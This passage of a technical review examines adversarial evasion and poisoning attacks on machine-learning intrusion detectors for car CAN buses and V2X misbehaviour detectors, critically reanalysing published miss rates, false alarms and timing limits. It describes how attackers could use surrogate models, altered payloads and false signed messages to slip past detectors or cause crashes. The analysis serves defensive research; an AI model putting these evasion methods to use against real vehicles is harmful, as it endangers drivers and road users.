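Each step treats the boundary as if it were straight and moves the input to the nearest point on it. The method repeats this until the detector's decision changes, usually overshooting slightly so that the input crosses the boundary. For an anomaly detector, Longari and colleagues use the anomaly score minus the alarm threshold as g.

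Carlini and Wagner proposed their attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives it in this form:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c × f(x′), where f(x′) = max(0, maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′))

Zᵢ is the model's raw score for class *i*, *t* is the class the attacker wants, and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty *f* falls to zero once *t* has the highest score, and the method then only has to shrink the change. Szegedy and colleagues had used the ordinary training loss, which never quite reaches zero, as the penalty.

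### Missed attacks and false alarms

An attacker may want a malicious message to pass as normal or a normal message to set off an alarm. If a malicious message evades detection, a forged command or sensor reading reaches the brakes or the engine without warning. Induced false alarms do damage more slowly, by eroding trust as ordinary false alarms do. Hossain and Moriano note that they can also trigger unnecessary protective measures.

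False alarms are harder to define in this setting. An attacker with access to the bus can set off most detectors by sending an obviously malicious frame, but that alarm would be correct. Hossain and Moriano instead make small changes to recorded normal frames and count an alarm on any of them as false. But a frame that an attacker has altered is no longer genuine, so a security engineer might want the alarm.

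The attack success rate, the usual measure of an attack's strength, can overstate the attack's effect. For missed attacks, Hossain and Moriano define it as the share of altered malicious frames that the detector classifies as normal, which includes frames it would have missed anyway. Their neural network missed about 25% of malicious frames before anyone altered them, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of about 25%. The increase over the miss rate on the same frames before alteration is a better measure.

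### What the attacker knows

All the formulas above require the model's gradients, which an attacker can calculate only with a copy of the model or a substitute for it. Researchers therefore classify attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but they disagree about what "grey-box" means. The table compares Longari and colleagues' definitions with those in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026), which studies detectors for networks of internet-connected devices.

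| Attacker | Longari and colleagues | Debicha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Knows the model and its training data | Knows the model and its training data |
| Grey-box | Has the training data but doesn't know the model | Has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture without the training data |
| Black-box | Has neither, but can record data from a similar vehicle | Has no direct access to the model |

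The two grey-box attackers have almost opposite knowledge, so their results aren't comparable. Other studies grade attackers by the share of the training data they have seen. The label "white-box" can also mislead. Hossain and Moriano assume an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, but they calculate all their adversarial examples on a neural network and reuse them against four tree-based models, which have no gradients. For those four models, the test measures how well an attack on a different model transfers.

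An attacker's knowledge of the detector is separate from their control over the bus. The attacker in *CANMentor* (2026) can read all traffic, inject frames and carry out masquerades, but someone with all these abilities may still know nothing about the detector.

### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker who can't obtain the detector can train a surrogate, a stand-in model for the same task, and craft adversarial examples against it. This works if the examples transfer, meaning they also fool the real detector. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transfer, even between models with different architectures or separate training data. A plausible reason is that models trained for the same task on similar data learn similar decision boundaries.

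Transfer is far from certain, and it can work better in one direction than the other. Szegedy and colleagues compared two digit-recognition networks that differed only in the size of their layers. Examples made on the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, but examples made on the smaller fooled the larger only 6.6% of the time. Stronger random noise fooled neither. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change may transfer especially poorly, because its examples end up just across the surrogate's decision boundary, and the real detector's boundary may lie slightly further away.

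An attacker can fairly easily train a surrogate detector for a car. Manufacturers sell many vehicles of the same model, and Longari and colleagues point out that an attacker could record traffic from one of them. The attacker could instead send test messages to the real detector and observe how it classifies them. This would be difficult in a car if the detector doesn't report its results on the bus, and every failed attempt might raise an alarm.

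### What makes a CAN bus harder to attack than an image

CAN helps the attacker in one respect, because it is digital and a payload reaches the detector exactly as the attacker sent it. An altered image may have to be printed and photographed, as in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, and some of the changes then lose their effect. The other differences between CAN and images mostly favour the defender.

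Payloads consist of whole numbers, so the attacker has to round the fractional changes that the attacks above produce, and the rounded message may no longer fool the model. Some fields don't allow small changes at all. A one-bit flag, such as whether the reverse light is on, can only stay the same or flip. A small change to a byte can also be a large change to a signal. If a signal takes up two bytes, adding 1 to the more significant byte raises the signal's value by 256.

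An attacker effectively can't change a frame's identifier or length, because ECUs accept only the identifiers that the manufacturer has configured, each with a set length. A frame with any other identifier or length would be ignored or easy to spot. Hossain and Moriano therefore let their attacker change only the eight data bytes. Longari and colleagues found that payloads also contain constant bits, counters that increase by one with each frame, and checksums calculated from the other contents, and they restricted changes to physical values and flags. If an attacker alters a signal without correcting the checksum, the receiving unit may reject the message.

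Signals also depend on one another. Engine speed, road speed and gear must be consistent, and a detector that has learned this relationship may flag a change in only one of them. An attacker who controls one ECU can't necessarily alter the related signals that other ECUs send. If the detector's input is a window of traffic, most of it may be genuine messages that the attacker can't control.

An attacker has little time to compute altered messages while the bus is running. Iterative attacks run the model many times for each message, and some ECUs send a new message every few hundredths of a second. Each new frame also changes the context the detector uses to evaluate the next one. An attacker could prepare altered messages in advance, but they are likely to work only if the traffic at the time closely resembles the traffic they were prepared for. Longari and colleagues found that such close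 matches were common for only two of the 12 identifiers they tested.

Finally, the altered message must still do harm by making the receiving unit do what the attacker wants. With images, a small limit on the size of the change ensures that a person sees the same object as before. Nobody looks at a CAN frame, so an attacker has no reason to keep a change small for its own sake, and a numerical limit is a poor test of whether the message still does harm. Hossain and Moriano state that their limit doesn't guarantee that a frame keeps its meaning. In some of Longari and colleagues' tests, the attack method moved a forged signal so close to its normal value that the result was almost the same as no attack. Counting these cases as successful evasions overstates the danger. Recorded traffic can't show whether altered messages would do harm, because it doesn't include the vehicle's reaction to them.

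### Changes to features and changes on the bus

Many detectors read features, which are numbers calculated from the traffic, rather than the raw traffic itself. One example is the average interval between frames. In an experiment, a researcher can change any feature directly in a table of data, which can create combinations of values that no possible traffic would produce. A real attacker can change features only indirectly, by sending, delaying or withholding messages.

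Debicha and colleagues divide the features of ordinary network traffic into three groups. An attacker can directly change the duration of a connection and the number of packets and bytes sent. Other features, such as the packet rate, are calculated from these. The attacker can't change the type of protocol or the replies from the other side. If a connection has ten packets in five seconds, its rate must be two packets a second. An adversarial example that changes only the rate, to three, may fool the model, but no real connection could have those values.

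On CAN, how easily an attacker can turn altered features into real traffic depends on which features the detector uses. If the features are the eight payload bytes, an attacker can transmit any combination of whole numbers from 0 to 255, even one that is meaningless to the receiving unit. Timing features are harder to control because genuine frames keep arriving unless the attacker silences their sender, and higher-priority frames can delay the attacker's own. Attacks that edit timing features directly are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do in a car.

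### Poisoning the training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds malicious or wrongly labelled examples to the training data so that the detector learns the wrong patterns, for instance that a certain kind of forged message is normal. The attacker needs access to that data, and the examples may also have to get past human experts or an earlier version of the detector. Debicha and colleagues consider evasion more practical because outsiders seldom have access to training data. A manufacturer that trains a detector on its own recordings can restrict access to them, but this protection is weaker when many vehicles help train a shared model.

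## How well do these attacks work on in-vehicle detectors?

In published tests, evasion attacks sometimes had no effect on in-vehicle detectors and sometimes made them miss almost every malicious message. The results depended on the detector, the forged message and the attacker's knowledge. They also depended on how researchers counted successes, because several success rates include malicious messages that the detector had missed even before they were altered.

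### How much the attacker's knowledge matters

Longari and colleagues tested their six detectors of different sizes on the Car-Hacking and ReCAN datasets against white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers. When the attacker knew the model, the strongest attack method reduced recall by an average of 30.9 percentage points. The average reduction was about 10.4 points when the attacker did not have the model and had to prepare the messages on a surrogate.

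About a third of the effect therefore carried over from the surrogate to the real detector. The grey-box attacker's access to the training data seems to have helped little, since the black-box attacker achieved similar reductions. This suggests that a manufacturer gains more from hiding the model than from hiding the data. But the model may be hard to hide if every car of the same type carries a copy. An attacker who bought one of these cars and extracted the detector from its memory would have white-box knowledge.

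These averages include attacks that the detectors missed even before they were altered. For instance, the small autoencoder found none of the unaltered injected replays, so altering them could not reduce its recall. Such cases lower the average reduction, so the average reduction for attacks that a detector normally finds must have been larger.

In an earlier test, attacks had a large effect even though the attacker had little knowledge. Aloraini, Javed and Rana (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks*, assumed that the attacker can record normal traffic through the diagnostic port but knows nothing about the detector and never sees its decisions. The attacker also needs malicious examples to train a surrogate. Of the four attacks in the Car-Hacking dataset, only denial of service was easy to simulate, so the researchers added simulated flooding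 to the normal traffic. They then used the surrogate to create adversarial examples and tested them on two detectors.

Under attack, the F1-score of a neural network fell from 95% to 38%, and that of MTH-IDS, the hybrid system that combines tree-based models with clustering, fell from 97% to 79%. The detectors Aloraini and colleagues tested were vulnerable even though they used only about ten inputs per frame, compared with more than 80 in a common dataset for ordinary computer networks. The researchers had wondered whether the simplicity of CAN frames might protect detectors, because adversarial examples are usually easiest to find when a model has many inputs.

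The F1-score also reflects false alarms, which Aloraini and colleagues found particularly easy to induce, so the results do not show that this attack was several times stronger than the transferred attacks in Longari and colleagues' tests. Although the attack is labelled "black-box", Aloraini and colleagues' attacker had the advantage of normal traffic for the surrogate from the same dataset as the detectors' training data, though from a separate recording. A real attacker with a different car of the same model might do less well.

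### Missed attacks before and after alteration

Hossain and Moriano altered malicious frames from ROAD and tested five classifiers on them. The attacker could change each payload byte by at most one unit in some tests and five in others. In the most extreme result, the neural network detected none of the altered frames, a 100% success rate for the attack.

That result comes from a single type of attack, a forged engine coolant temperature, and from only six altered frames. The network had already missed all 88 malicious frames in the original recording, so the alteration made no difference. The four tree-based models missed 26 or 27 of the 88 original frames, about 30%, and three to six of the six altered ones. With six altered frames, each additional miss raises the miss rate by 17 points.

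The other recordings provide better evidence. The table shows the share of malicious frames each model missed before and after PGD, the iterative attack with a random start, altered them at the larger budget. The rates before alteration are calculated from the error counts for all malicious frames in each recording.

| Attack | Decision tree | Random forest | Extra trees | XGBoost | Neural network |
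|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random payloads | 0% → 31% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 51% | 2% → 4% |
| Forged maximum speed | 3% → 45% | 3% → 53% | 3% → 19% | 3% → 50% | 25% → 21% |
| Reverse light off | 43% → 95% | 44% → 100% | 43% → 100% | 43% → 99% | 63% → 86% |
| Reverse light on | 2% → 95% | 2% → 93% | 2% → 50% | 2% → 93% | 11% → 46% |

The last row gives the cleanest comparison because its altered set contains all 15,195 malicious frames. The altered sets in the other rows contain only some of them, which probably explains why the neural network appears to get better at detecting forged speeds. Three of the tree-based models went from missing about 2% of the "reverse light on" frames to missing more than 90%. Very small changes caused much of this increase. The single decision tree missed 59% even when each byte could change by at most one unit.

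All five models did badly on "reverse light off" even without evasion. The classifiers examine one payload at a time, and the reverse light is off for most of any drive, so many of the forged frames probably look like genuine ones. FGSM, the single-step attack, has a published success rate of 44% against the decision tree in this test, but the tree had missed 43% of the original frames, so almost all of the 44% was due to frames it missed without the attack.

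The same check shows that FGSM and its iterative version, BIM, had almost no effect in these tests. For "reverse light on", the four tree-based models missed 273, 258, 273 and 324 frames both before and after alteration. The neural network missed nine fewer after alteration. Raising the budget from one unit to five changed none of these counts. PGD differs from BIM mainly in its random starting point, so random changes to the bytes may account for part of its effect. A control test with random changes of the same size would have shown how much, but Hossain and Moriano don't report one.

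They conclude that extra trees, a group of decision trees with partly random thresholds, offers the best balance, with attack success rates generally below 60%. But on "reverse light off", extra trees missed 84% of the altered frames at the smaller budget and 99.7% at the larger one. If we combine all the altered malicious frames at the larger budget, about 37,000, the neural network missed 42%, extra trees 46%, and the other three models between 74% and 77%.

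Even so, the neural network's narrow lead is weak evidence that it is robust. Hossain and Moriano calculated all the adversarial examples on a neural network, yet the trees' miss rates rose more in nearly every test. The attacks were therefore probably far from the strongest possible against neural networks.

Some of the published numbers also conflict. For the decision tree on "reverse light on", the counts of missed attacks and false alarms after FGSM imply an MCC of about 0.93, but the paper gives 0.117. Hossain and Moriano calculated the coefficient in a separate test that mixed normal and malicious frames, where the models evidently made far more errors. Until someone explains the difference, readers can place only limited confidence in the exact miss rates. The results also don't show that any model can resist evasion when an attacker forges several related signals together. The paper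 reports no missed attacks of that type only because no valid altered frames reached the detectors.

### False alarms

Even when no one tries to evade them, Hossain and Moriano's detectors raise far too many false alarms for use in a car. On 450,554 normal test frames, the neural network raised 384 false alarms and the decision tree raised 941. At 2,000 frames a second, that is about 1.7 and 4.2 false alarms every second.

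Altering normal frames increased false-alarm rates only slightly in most of Hossain and Moriano's tests. The highest was 1.8%, for the neural network on the coolant-temperature recording, where it had raised no false alarms before. At that rate, an attacker would have to send about 56 altered frames on average to cause one false alarm. Hossain and Moriano describe the models as robust to induced false alarms. But a driver who already gets several false alarms a second would hardly notice another, so this kind of robustness has little practical value.

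An earlier test on Car-Hacking gave almost the opposite result. Aloraini and Javed (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks in Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained the same five types of model and altered all 14.2 million normal frames in their data. They let the attacker change only the payload bytes, as Hossain and Moriano later did. Besides the gradient-based methods, they used an attack designed for decision trees, which finds a nearby branch with a different classification and changes only the values needed to reach it. The table shows the share of altered normal frames that set off an alarm at the larger of their two settings, a nominal change of five units per byte.

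| Model | False alarms before alteration | FGSM | PGD | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 914 | 39% | 8% | 26% |
| Decision tree | 1 | 68% | 17% | 89% |
| Random forest | 0 | 66% | 8% | 61% |
| Extra trees | 0 | 64% | 0.8% | 75% |
| XGBoost | 0 | 49% | 3% | 0.9% |

Performance on clean data did not predict robustness here. The decision tree raised only one false alarm on the original frames, a rate of one every two hours at 2,000 frames a second, but it misclassified nearly nine in ten altered frames. The neural network had the most false alarms on clean data but was one of the two most robust models. At error rates like these, an attacker would need to alter only a few frames to cause an alarm.

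The F1-score again does not reflect much of the damage. At the smaller setting, FGSM caused the neural network to raise 298,765 false alarms, but the network's F1-score was still 99%. An attacker who could alter all normal traffic in this way would cause about 42 false alarms a second.

Part of the contrast with ROAD may come from the training data. Car-Hacking contains 491,847 fuzzing frames, about 3% of the total, while the ROAD recordings that Hossain and Moriano used contain 1,061, or 0.07%. A classifier trained on many random payloads may learn to label any unfamiliar combination of bytes as fuzzing, including a normal frame with a few bytes slightly changed. Consistent with this, Aloraini and Javed report that their models mostly labelled the misclassified frames as fuzzing or as forged gear and engine-speed messages. Another difference is that the detectors trained on Car-Hacking could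 use the identifier and the length code as well as the payload.

In the table, PGD caused false alarms on 8% of frames, compared with 39% for FGSM, although PGD should do at least about as well as FGSM against the network on which it is calculated. The PGD attack probably did not use its full budget, and a better version might have caused more false alarms. In Hossain and Moriano's tests, PGD did far better than FGSM, so neither paper's ranking of attacks is likely to hold for other detectors.

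### Do larger models resist better?

Longari and colleagues' averages seem to show that larger detectors resist attacks better. Under white-box attack, the smallest of their six networks had an average recall of 0.35. The largest, an autoencoder called CANdito that reads a sequence of messages, had 0.71. If size itself protected a detector, a robust one would be harder to fit on an ECU.

Most of this evidence has another explanation. The smallest network is the autoencoder that reads one message at a time, so it scores zero on every test with injected replays, which lowers its average. Some of the gap between 0.35 and 0.71 existed before the attack, and the gap reflects how much traffic each model receives as input as well as how many weights it has.

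More similar models don't support the idea either, since long- and short-window versions of the predictors did about equally well under attack. CANdito itself was not reliably safe. In one test, messages prepared on a different model reduced its recall to 0.14, well below even its average against attackers who knew everything about it.

Hossain and Moriano also tested tree-based models. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, so it is much larger than a single tree. Under PGD at the larger budget, it still missed more altered frames than the single tree in three of the table's four rows, and only slightly fewer in the fourth. Extra trees also combines many trees but missed far fewer frames in three rows.

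The difference probably comes from where the trees' thresholds are. In a random forest, each tree uses the best threshold found on similar data, so many trees may have nearly the same threshold, and one small change can move a frame past all of them. Extra trees chooses thresholds partly at random, which spreads them out. However, this didn't protect extra trees against induced false alarms on Car-Hacking, where the attack designed for decision trees succeeded on 75% of frames, more often than against the random forest.

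Small models can also do comparatively well. Hossain and Moriano's neural network has four layers of 16 neurons and fewer than 1,000 weights, which is small even for an automotive microcontroller. Under attack, its miss rate rose less than that of most tree-based models, but it started higher and the attack on it was probably weak.

A larger detector can take longer to attack without being harder to fool. In *Leveraging Trustworthy AI for Automotive Security in Multi-Domain Operations*, Barletta, Caivano and colleagues (2025) measured how long an attacker needs to prepare adversarial examples without access to the model's internals. The attack estimates the slope of the model's output by submitting many slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs. Extrapolating from about five minutes of computation, they estimated that preparing 92,270 examples against a random forest of 81 trees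 would take about 31 hours on a desktop computer. For random forests, the time grew in proportion to the number of trees. It also grew for gradient boosting, another method that combines trees, but not consistently for XGBoost.

Barletta and colleagues suggest that developers could deter attackers by using more trees. The benefit looks small, because 31 hours for 92,270 examples is 1.2 seconds each, and an attacker may need only a few. More trees probably slow the attack because every query has to pass through every tree, so they would also slow the detector and use more processor time on every frame. The attacker also needs to see the detector's answers, which Barletta and colleagues assume is possible after breaking into the detector or a unit connected to it.

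They did not measure how many of these examples evade detection. They cite their earlier study, in which the same method reduced weighted accuracy by about 70% on another CAN dataset, OTIDS, for detectors including a random forest and XGBoost. Having many trees evidently didn't stop the attack once the attacker had enough time.

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train the same design in several sizes, give each version the same input, and compare results only on attacks that every version detects when they are unaltered. None of these comparisons meets those conditions. They do show that adding weights or trees is not a dependable defence, and that a small detector is not necessarily easy to fool.

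### From recorded traffic to a moving car

All these results come from recorded traffic. Longari and colleagues had no vehicle to test their attacks on, but they examined two obstacles an attacker would face in a real one.

Many of the messages that escaped detection in the tests were no longer harmful, because the attack had moved their forged values close to the genuine ones. The average 30.9-point drop in recall therefore overstates the increase in danger.

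A supervised classifier may be more exposed in this respect. It has learned to recognise particular forgeries, and an altered frame can move away from those examples without becoming more like normal traffic. In Hossain and Moriano's tests, a forged maximum speed could be lowered by a few units and still be dangerously wrong. The outcome is less certain for the reverse light, because changing a byte by one unit may switch the light's state. Some of the frames the classifiers missed may no longer have carried a false signal, and the recordings aren't enough to tell how many.

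The other obstacle is timing, since messages prepared in advance worked reliably for only two of the 12 identifiers that Longari and colleagues tested. An attacker who wants to interfere with a particular function, such as braking, can't choose freely among identifiers, so this limit may rule out many of the most dangerous targets. This limit doesn't apply in the same way to a detector that classifies each frame on its own, because earlier traffic doesn't affect the classification.

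Altering the payload also does not hide an injected frame from a check on message timing, which the payload classifiers in these tests lacked. To evade a timing check, the attacker would need to use a masquerade attack.

The review *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity* (2026) describes evasion as practically relevant to in-vehicle detectors, citing Longari and colleagues and Aloraini and colleagues. Both show that the models are vulnerable, but neither shows an altered message reaching a control unit and changing what a vehicle does. Hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects real control units to a simulated vehicle, could test this without putting a driver at risk. The detector would have to process the altered messages at bus speed, and researchers could see whether the control unit accepted them and how it responded.

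## What changes when the detector judges messages from other vehicles?

A detector on a CAN bus looks for frames that an attacker has forged or held back. V2X messages carry digital signatures that stop outsiders from forging them, so the remaining threat is a sender with valid credentials that reports false information. Researchers call this misbehaviour, and a misbehaviour detector has to judge whether a message's contents are believable.

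### Signed messages with false contents

A vehicle with a V2X radio broadcasts its position, speed, acceleration and heading, usually ten times a second. North American standards call this broadcast a Basic Safety Message, and European standards call it a Cooperative Awareness Message. Other vehicles can use it to anticipate a collision with a car that their own sensors can't see.

The signature proves that the sender holds a valid certificate and that nobody has altered the message in transit, but not that the reported position is right. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways false reports could cause a crash. A leading vehicle may report a false speed or position, causing the vehicle behind it to brake too late. A vehicle approaching a junction may send false reports that make others underestimate the risk of a side-on collision.

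A dishonest vehicle has an easier task in some respects than an attacker on a CAN bus, where signals from other ECUs may contradict a forged value. It writes its whole message, so it can change position, speed and heading together and keep them consistent. But it also signs everything it sends, so a receiver that notices the deception can send the messages as evidence to a misbehaviour authority, which can revoke the sender's certificate.

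### Checking a message against physics

A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 2 m between two messages sent 0.1 seconds apart. If its reported position jumps by 50 m, the position or the speed must be wrong. The simplest misbehaviour detectors apply such checks as fixed rules. Learned detectors are usually supervised classifiers or anomaly detectors that take each sender's last few messages as input.

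Learned detectors also benefit from input features that reflect basic physics. In *VEHIGAN*, Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues split each vehicle's speed and acceleration into components along two map axes and added the change in position since the previous message. In honest traffic, these values should agree with each other. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random malicious example a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. An autoencoder's AUROC, averaged over 35 kinds of false message, was 0.66 on the original fields and 0.93 on the new features.

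Shahriar and colleagues compared seven detectors, and none could reliably detect a vehicle that always reports its position shifted by the same distance. The detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on this attack because the vehicle's reported movements remain physically consistent. An attacker can therefore evade them without adversarial examples. Shahriar and colleagues suggest checking positions against a map or giving the detector the original coordinates.

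Other researchers did detect constant offsets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) reports an F1-score of 0.98 for its detector and 0.72 for the tree-based model XGBoost. Perhaps the models had access to raw positions and learned where the roads in the simulated city are. If so, they might not work in another city.

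### The VeReMi datasets

Few vehicles use V2X radios, so researchers have hardly any recordings of real attacks and depend on simulated traffic. The best-known datasets belong to the VeReMi family. The original, from 2018, simulates city traffic at three densities and includes five kinds of false position. VeReMi Extension, from 2020, adds sensor errors and more attacks, including false speeds and delayed messages. A labelled version, *VeReMi_Extension*, contains about 3.2 million messages, of which 59% are normal.

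The newest VeReMi dataset, VeReMi NextGen (2026), adds motorways, several driver profiles and fixed training, validation and test sets. Its 15 attacks alter the recorded messages after the simulation, so researchers can add new attacks without rerunning it. The VASP tool simulates 68 attacks and supplied the data for *VEHIGAN*.

Shah (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Evaluation of ML-Based Misbehavior Detection in VANETs*, notes that recent detectors have reported accuracies above 95% on VeReMi, and several above 99%. As with Car-Hacking, these scores show only that a detector recognises the attacks in the dataset.

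VeReMi also can't show how false messages affect traffic, because its simulated vehicles don't react to them. Gaber and colleagues built a simulation of 1,870 vehicles in which 374 send false messages and 150 honest ones adjust their speed in response to the messages they receive. All nine groups of attacks led to speed commands based on false messages. In one recorded sequence, a vehicle reacted to a false message and then truthfully broadcast its new movement, which influenced a second vehicle. A detector on the second vehicle would be right to accept the broadcast, even though the attack had caused it.

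Gaber and colleagues switched off the simulator's usual check for a safe speed while a vehicle was following these commands, so the simulation may overstate the danger to a car that also brakes in response to its own sensors.

### How many messages must a receiver check?

The load depends on how many vehicles are in radio range:

messages per second = vehicles in range × messages per vehicle per second

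One published simulation, discussed below, has 50 vehicles on 2 km of road, each sending ten messages a second over a range of 300 m. A car in the middle receives messages from about 15 vehicles up to 300 m ahead and behind, or about 150 messages a second. Its detector therefore has about 6.7 ms to judge each message, more than ten times as long as a CAN detector has at 2,000 frames a second.

In dense traffic, the capacity of the radio channel limits how many messages the detector receives. Gaber and colleagues simulate a 6 Mbit/s channel. If a signed message takes 300 bytes, this channel can carry at most 2,500 messages a second, and somewhat fewer in practice because of the gaps between transmissions. The detector then has about 0.4 ms to judge each message, roughly the same as on a busy CAN bus.

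Memory use also grows with the number of senders, because the detector has to keep recent messages from each one. The detectors in *VEHIGAN* read 12 features from each of the last ten messages, which take 480 bytes per vehicle at four bytes per number, or 120 kB for 250 vehicles. This would fill most of the RAM on the smallest automotive microcontroller that Crocioni and colleagues tested, but only a small part of the memory in a typical on-board unit, which is a small computer with its own operating system. A roadside unit can be larger, since it usually has mains power and doesn't have to fit in a car. Both units also have to verify signatures and run safety applications, so the detector can't use the whole processor.

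### VehiGAN

Shahriar and colleagues designed VehiGAN to resist adversarial examples by combining several anomaly detectors. Each detector comes from a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces artificial messages, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. After training, the developers discard the generator and use the discriminator as the detector.

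The researchers trained 60 such pairs with different designs and kept the *m* discriminators that did best on a validation set containing known attacks. For each verdict, the system picks *k* of these at random and averages their scores, so an attacker can't be sure which models will judge a message.

They tested the system with FGSM, the single-step gradient attack, changing the inputs by up to 2%. On normal traffic, the aim was to cause false alarms. When the attacker knew the model, a 1% change raised a single discriminator's false-alarm rate from under 1% to about 50% on average, and a 2% change raised it to nearly 100%. Random changes of 1%, a control test missing from Hossain and Moriano's work on CAN, had no effect.

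The attack transferred poorly between discriminators, which is why combining them helped. At the 2% setting, examples prepared on the best discriminator caused false alarms on 25% to 70% of inputs in the others, compared with 20% to 60% for random noise of the same size. With at least five candidates and at least two in use, the false-alarm rate mostly stayed below 5% when the attacker knew only one of them. With more than five candidates and at least five in use, it stayed below 5% in most configurations even when the attacker knew all of them.

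These results are encouraging, but the attack was weak. The researchers didn't try an iterative attack such as PGD, which might find changes that fool several discriminators at once. They also seem to have changed each feature at each time step separately. A real sender can't do that, because several features come from the same field and most of the ten messages in a window have already gone out.

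Attacks that induce false alarms are also an odd threat in V2X. Only the sender can alter a signed message, so an attacker must normally trigger an alarm with messages from their own vehicle. This could waste the authority's time, but it would also draw attention to the attacker. Framing an honest vehicle would require access to that vehicle or interference with its sensors. The main robustness result in *VEHIGAN*, a 92% improvement in the false-positive rate, concerns attacks that induce false alarms.

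Missed attacks matter more, and FGSM failed to cause them even against single discriminators. Shahriar and colleagues explain that the changes moved malicious messages away from normal traffic in a new direction, so they still looked unusual. Smaller repeated steps might avoid this. *VehiGAN*, a 2025 journal version, also describes an attacker who sends false data and uses adversarial changes to mask it, and again reports that the detector resists attempts to cause missed attacks.

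The protection lowers average performance on inputs without adversarial perturbations. VehiGAN had the best score on 20 of the 35 attacks, but its average AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.93 for the autoencoder with the same features. It did particularly badly on false accelerations, perhaps because VASP produces noisy acceleration values even for benign vehicles.

Computation time depends on the software. On a desktop computer with an Intel i7-8700K processor, one discriminator took about 40 ms in its standard version and less than 0.4 ms in a lightweight version. Shahriar and colleagues compare the 40 ms with the 100 ms between messages, but that interval applies to a single sender. With 15 vehicles in range, the standard version would fall far behind unless it processed several vehicles' messages together.

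Ten lightweight discriminators running one after another would need up to 4 ms per message, which fits within the 6.7 ms available in light traffic. A full radio channel would leave time for only one discriminator, a configuration that FGSM easily fooled. An on-board unit would probably be slower than this desktop processor.

### Evasion through missing data

Radio messages get lost and sensors fail, so a V2X detector often has to work with incomplete data. Sedar and Kalalas examined whether an attacker could exploit these gaps. Their detector is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct classification and a penalty for each error. The penalty is larger for missed attacks. The detector reads a sequence of messages together with its own earlier classifications. Sedar and Kalalas compared this detector with XGBoost, which received the same messages as one long list of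 numbers.

The first attack replaces the missing values with false ones that resemble honest traffic. The attacker needs to know the average and spread of honest data but not the model. The table shows results for vehicles that report random speeds. In the rows marked "related", the chance that a value is missing depends on other fields in the message.

| Missing values | Detector | F1-score, gaps only | F1-score under attack | Attack success rate |
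|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, random | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.83 | 72% |
| 1%, random | XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.97 | 5% |
| 20%, random | Reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.88 | 58% |
| 20%, random | XGBoost | 0.80 | 0.74 | 35% |
| 20%, related | Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 20%, related | XGBoost | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.4% |

The attack's very high success rates against the reinforcement-learning detector can't refer to all malicious messages, because an F1-score of 0.83 is possible only if the detector finds at least 71% of them. The rates presumably cover only a subset, such as the messages that the attack altered. With 20% of values missing at random, the detector did better under attack than with ordinary gaps.

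XGBoost still resisted this attack better in most settings. Sedar and Kalalas attribute the difference to the other detector's reliance on sequences. Because that detector also takes its own earlier verdicts as input, one mistake may contribute to the next. The attack may be hard to carry out, since a sender would rarely know which of its values a receiver was missing.

The ranking changed when the attacker started with complete data and suppressed some of it. The reinforcement-learning detector's F1-score fell gradually, from 1.00 to 0.93 at the highest intensity. XGBoost's score dropped abruptly from 0.98 to 0.83 at a moderate intensity, mainly because the model flagged many legitimate messages, and stayed there as the intensity increased. Neither detector was consistently more robust, and both tests used only one kind of misbehaviour.

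In *Adversarial Robustness Evaluation of Learning-Based V2X Misbehavior Detection Systems*, Shah (2026) attacked four detector configurations on the VeReMi and VeReMi Extension datasets. The altered messages had to remain consistent in space, time and motion, which makes them more realistic than freely edited features. Detectors with near-perfect accuracy on ordinary tests could still miss many altered messages, and no design resisted every attack.

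Shah also found that bagging, which trains several copies of a model on different random samples of the data, didn't reliably improve robustness. This doesn't necessarily contradict VehiGAN's results. Combining models helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained the same way on similar data may share weaknesses.

### A detector that takes less than 50 microseconds

*Communication-Aware Quantum-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Resilient V2X Intrusion Detection and Mitigation* (2026) describes a detector built from a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Anwer, Faroog and colleagues say that it reaches a decision in less than 50 microseconds and suits vehicle hardware with limited resources. It runs on ordinary processors, despite the term "quantum-inspired" in the title.

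The measured times come from a desktop computer with an AMD Ryzen 5 5600X processor. They were below 50 microseconds only on two datasets of general computer-network traffic, at 32.5 and 45.7. On the four vehicle datasets, the detector took between 52.7 and 73.8 microseconds. It took 70.3 microseconds on VeReMi, the only V2X dataset among them.

That is still fast enough for a full radio channel, if an on-board unit is at most about five times slower. But the detector was only 52% accurate on VeReMi. We can calculate from the published recall and skill score that it flagged 53% of malicious messages and 48% of honest ones. With 150 honest messages arriving each second, it would raise about 72 false alarms a second.

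The way the data was prepared may be partly to blame, because a much slower group of tree-based models reached only 56% in the same test. Anwer and colleagues sampled 200,000 separate messages from VeReMi, which probably broke up the sequences that reveal implausible movement.

They also simulated the effect of their detector on V2X traffic, using the 50 vehicles in the load calculation above. They assumed that it catches 99.9% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, figures taken from its results on Car-Hacking. The simulated benefits therefore depend on accuracy that the detector reached on CAN frames but not on V2X messages.

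Anwer and colleagues leave testing the model against adversarial perturbations to future work, so their speed claim does not show whether the model is robust.

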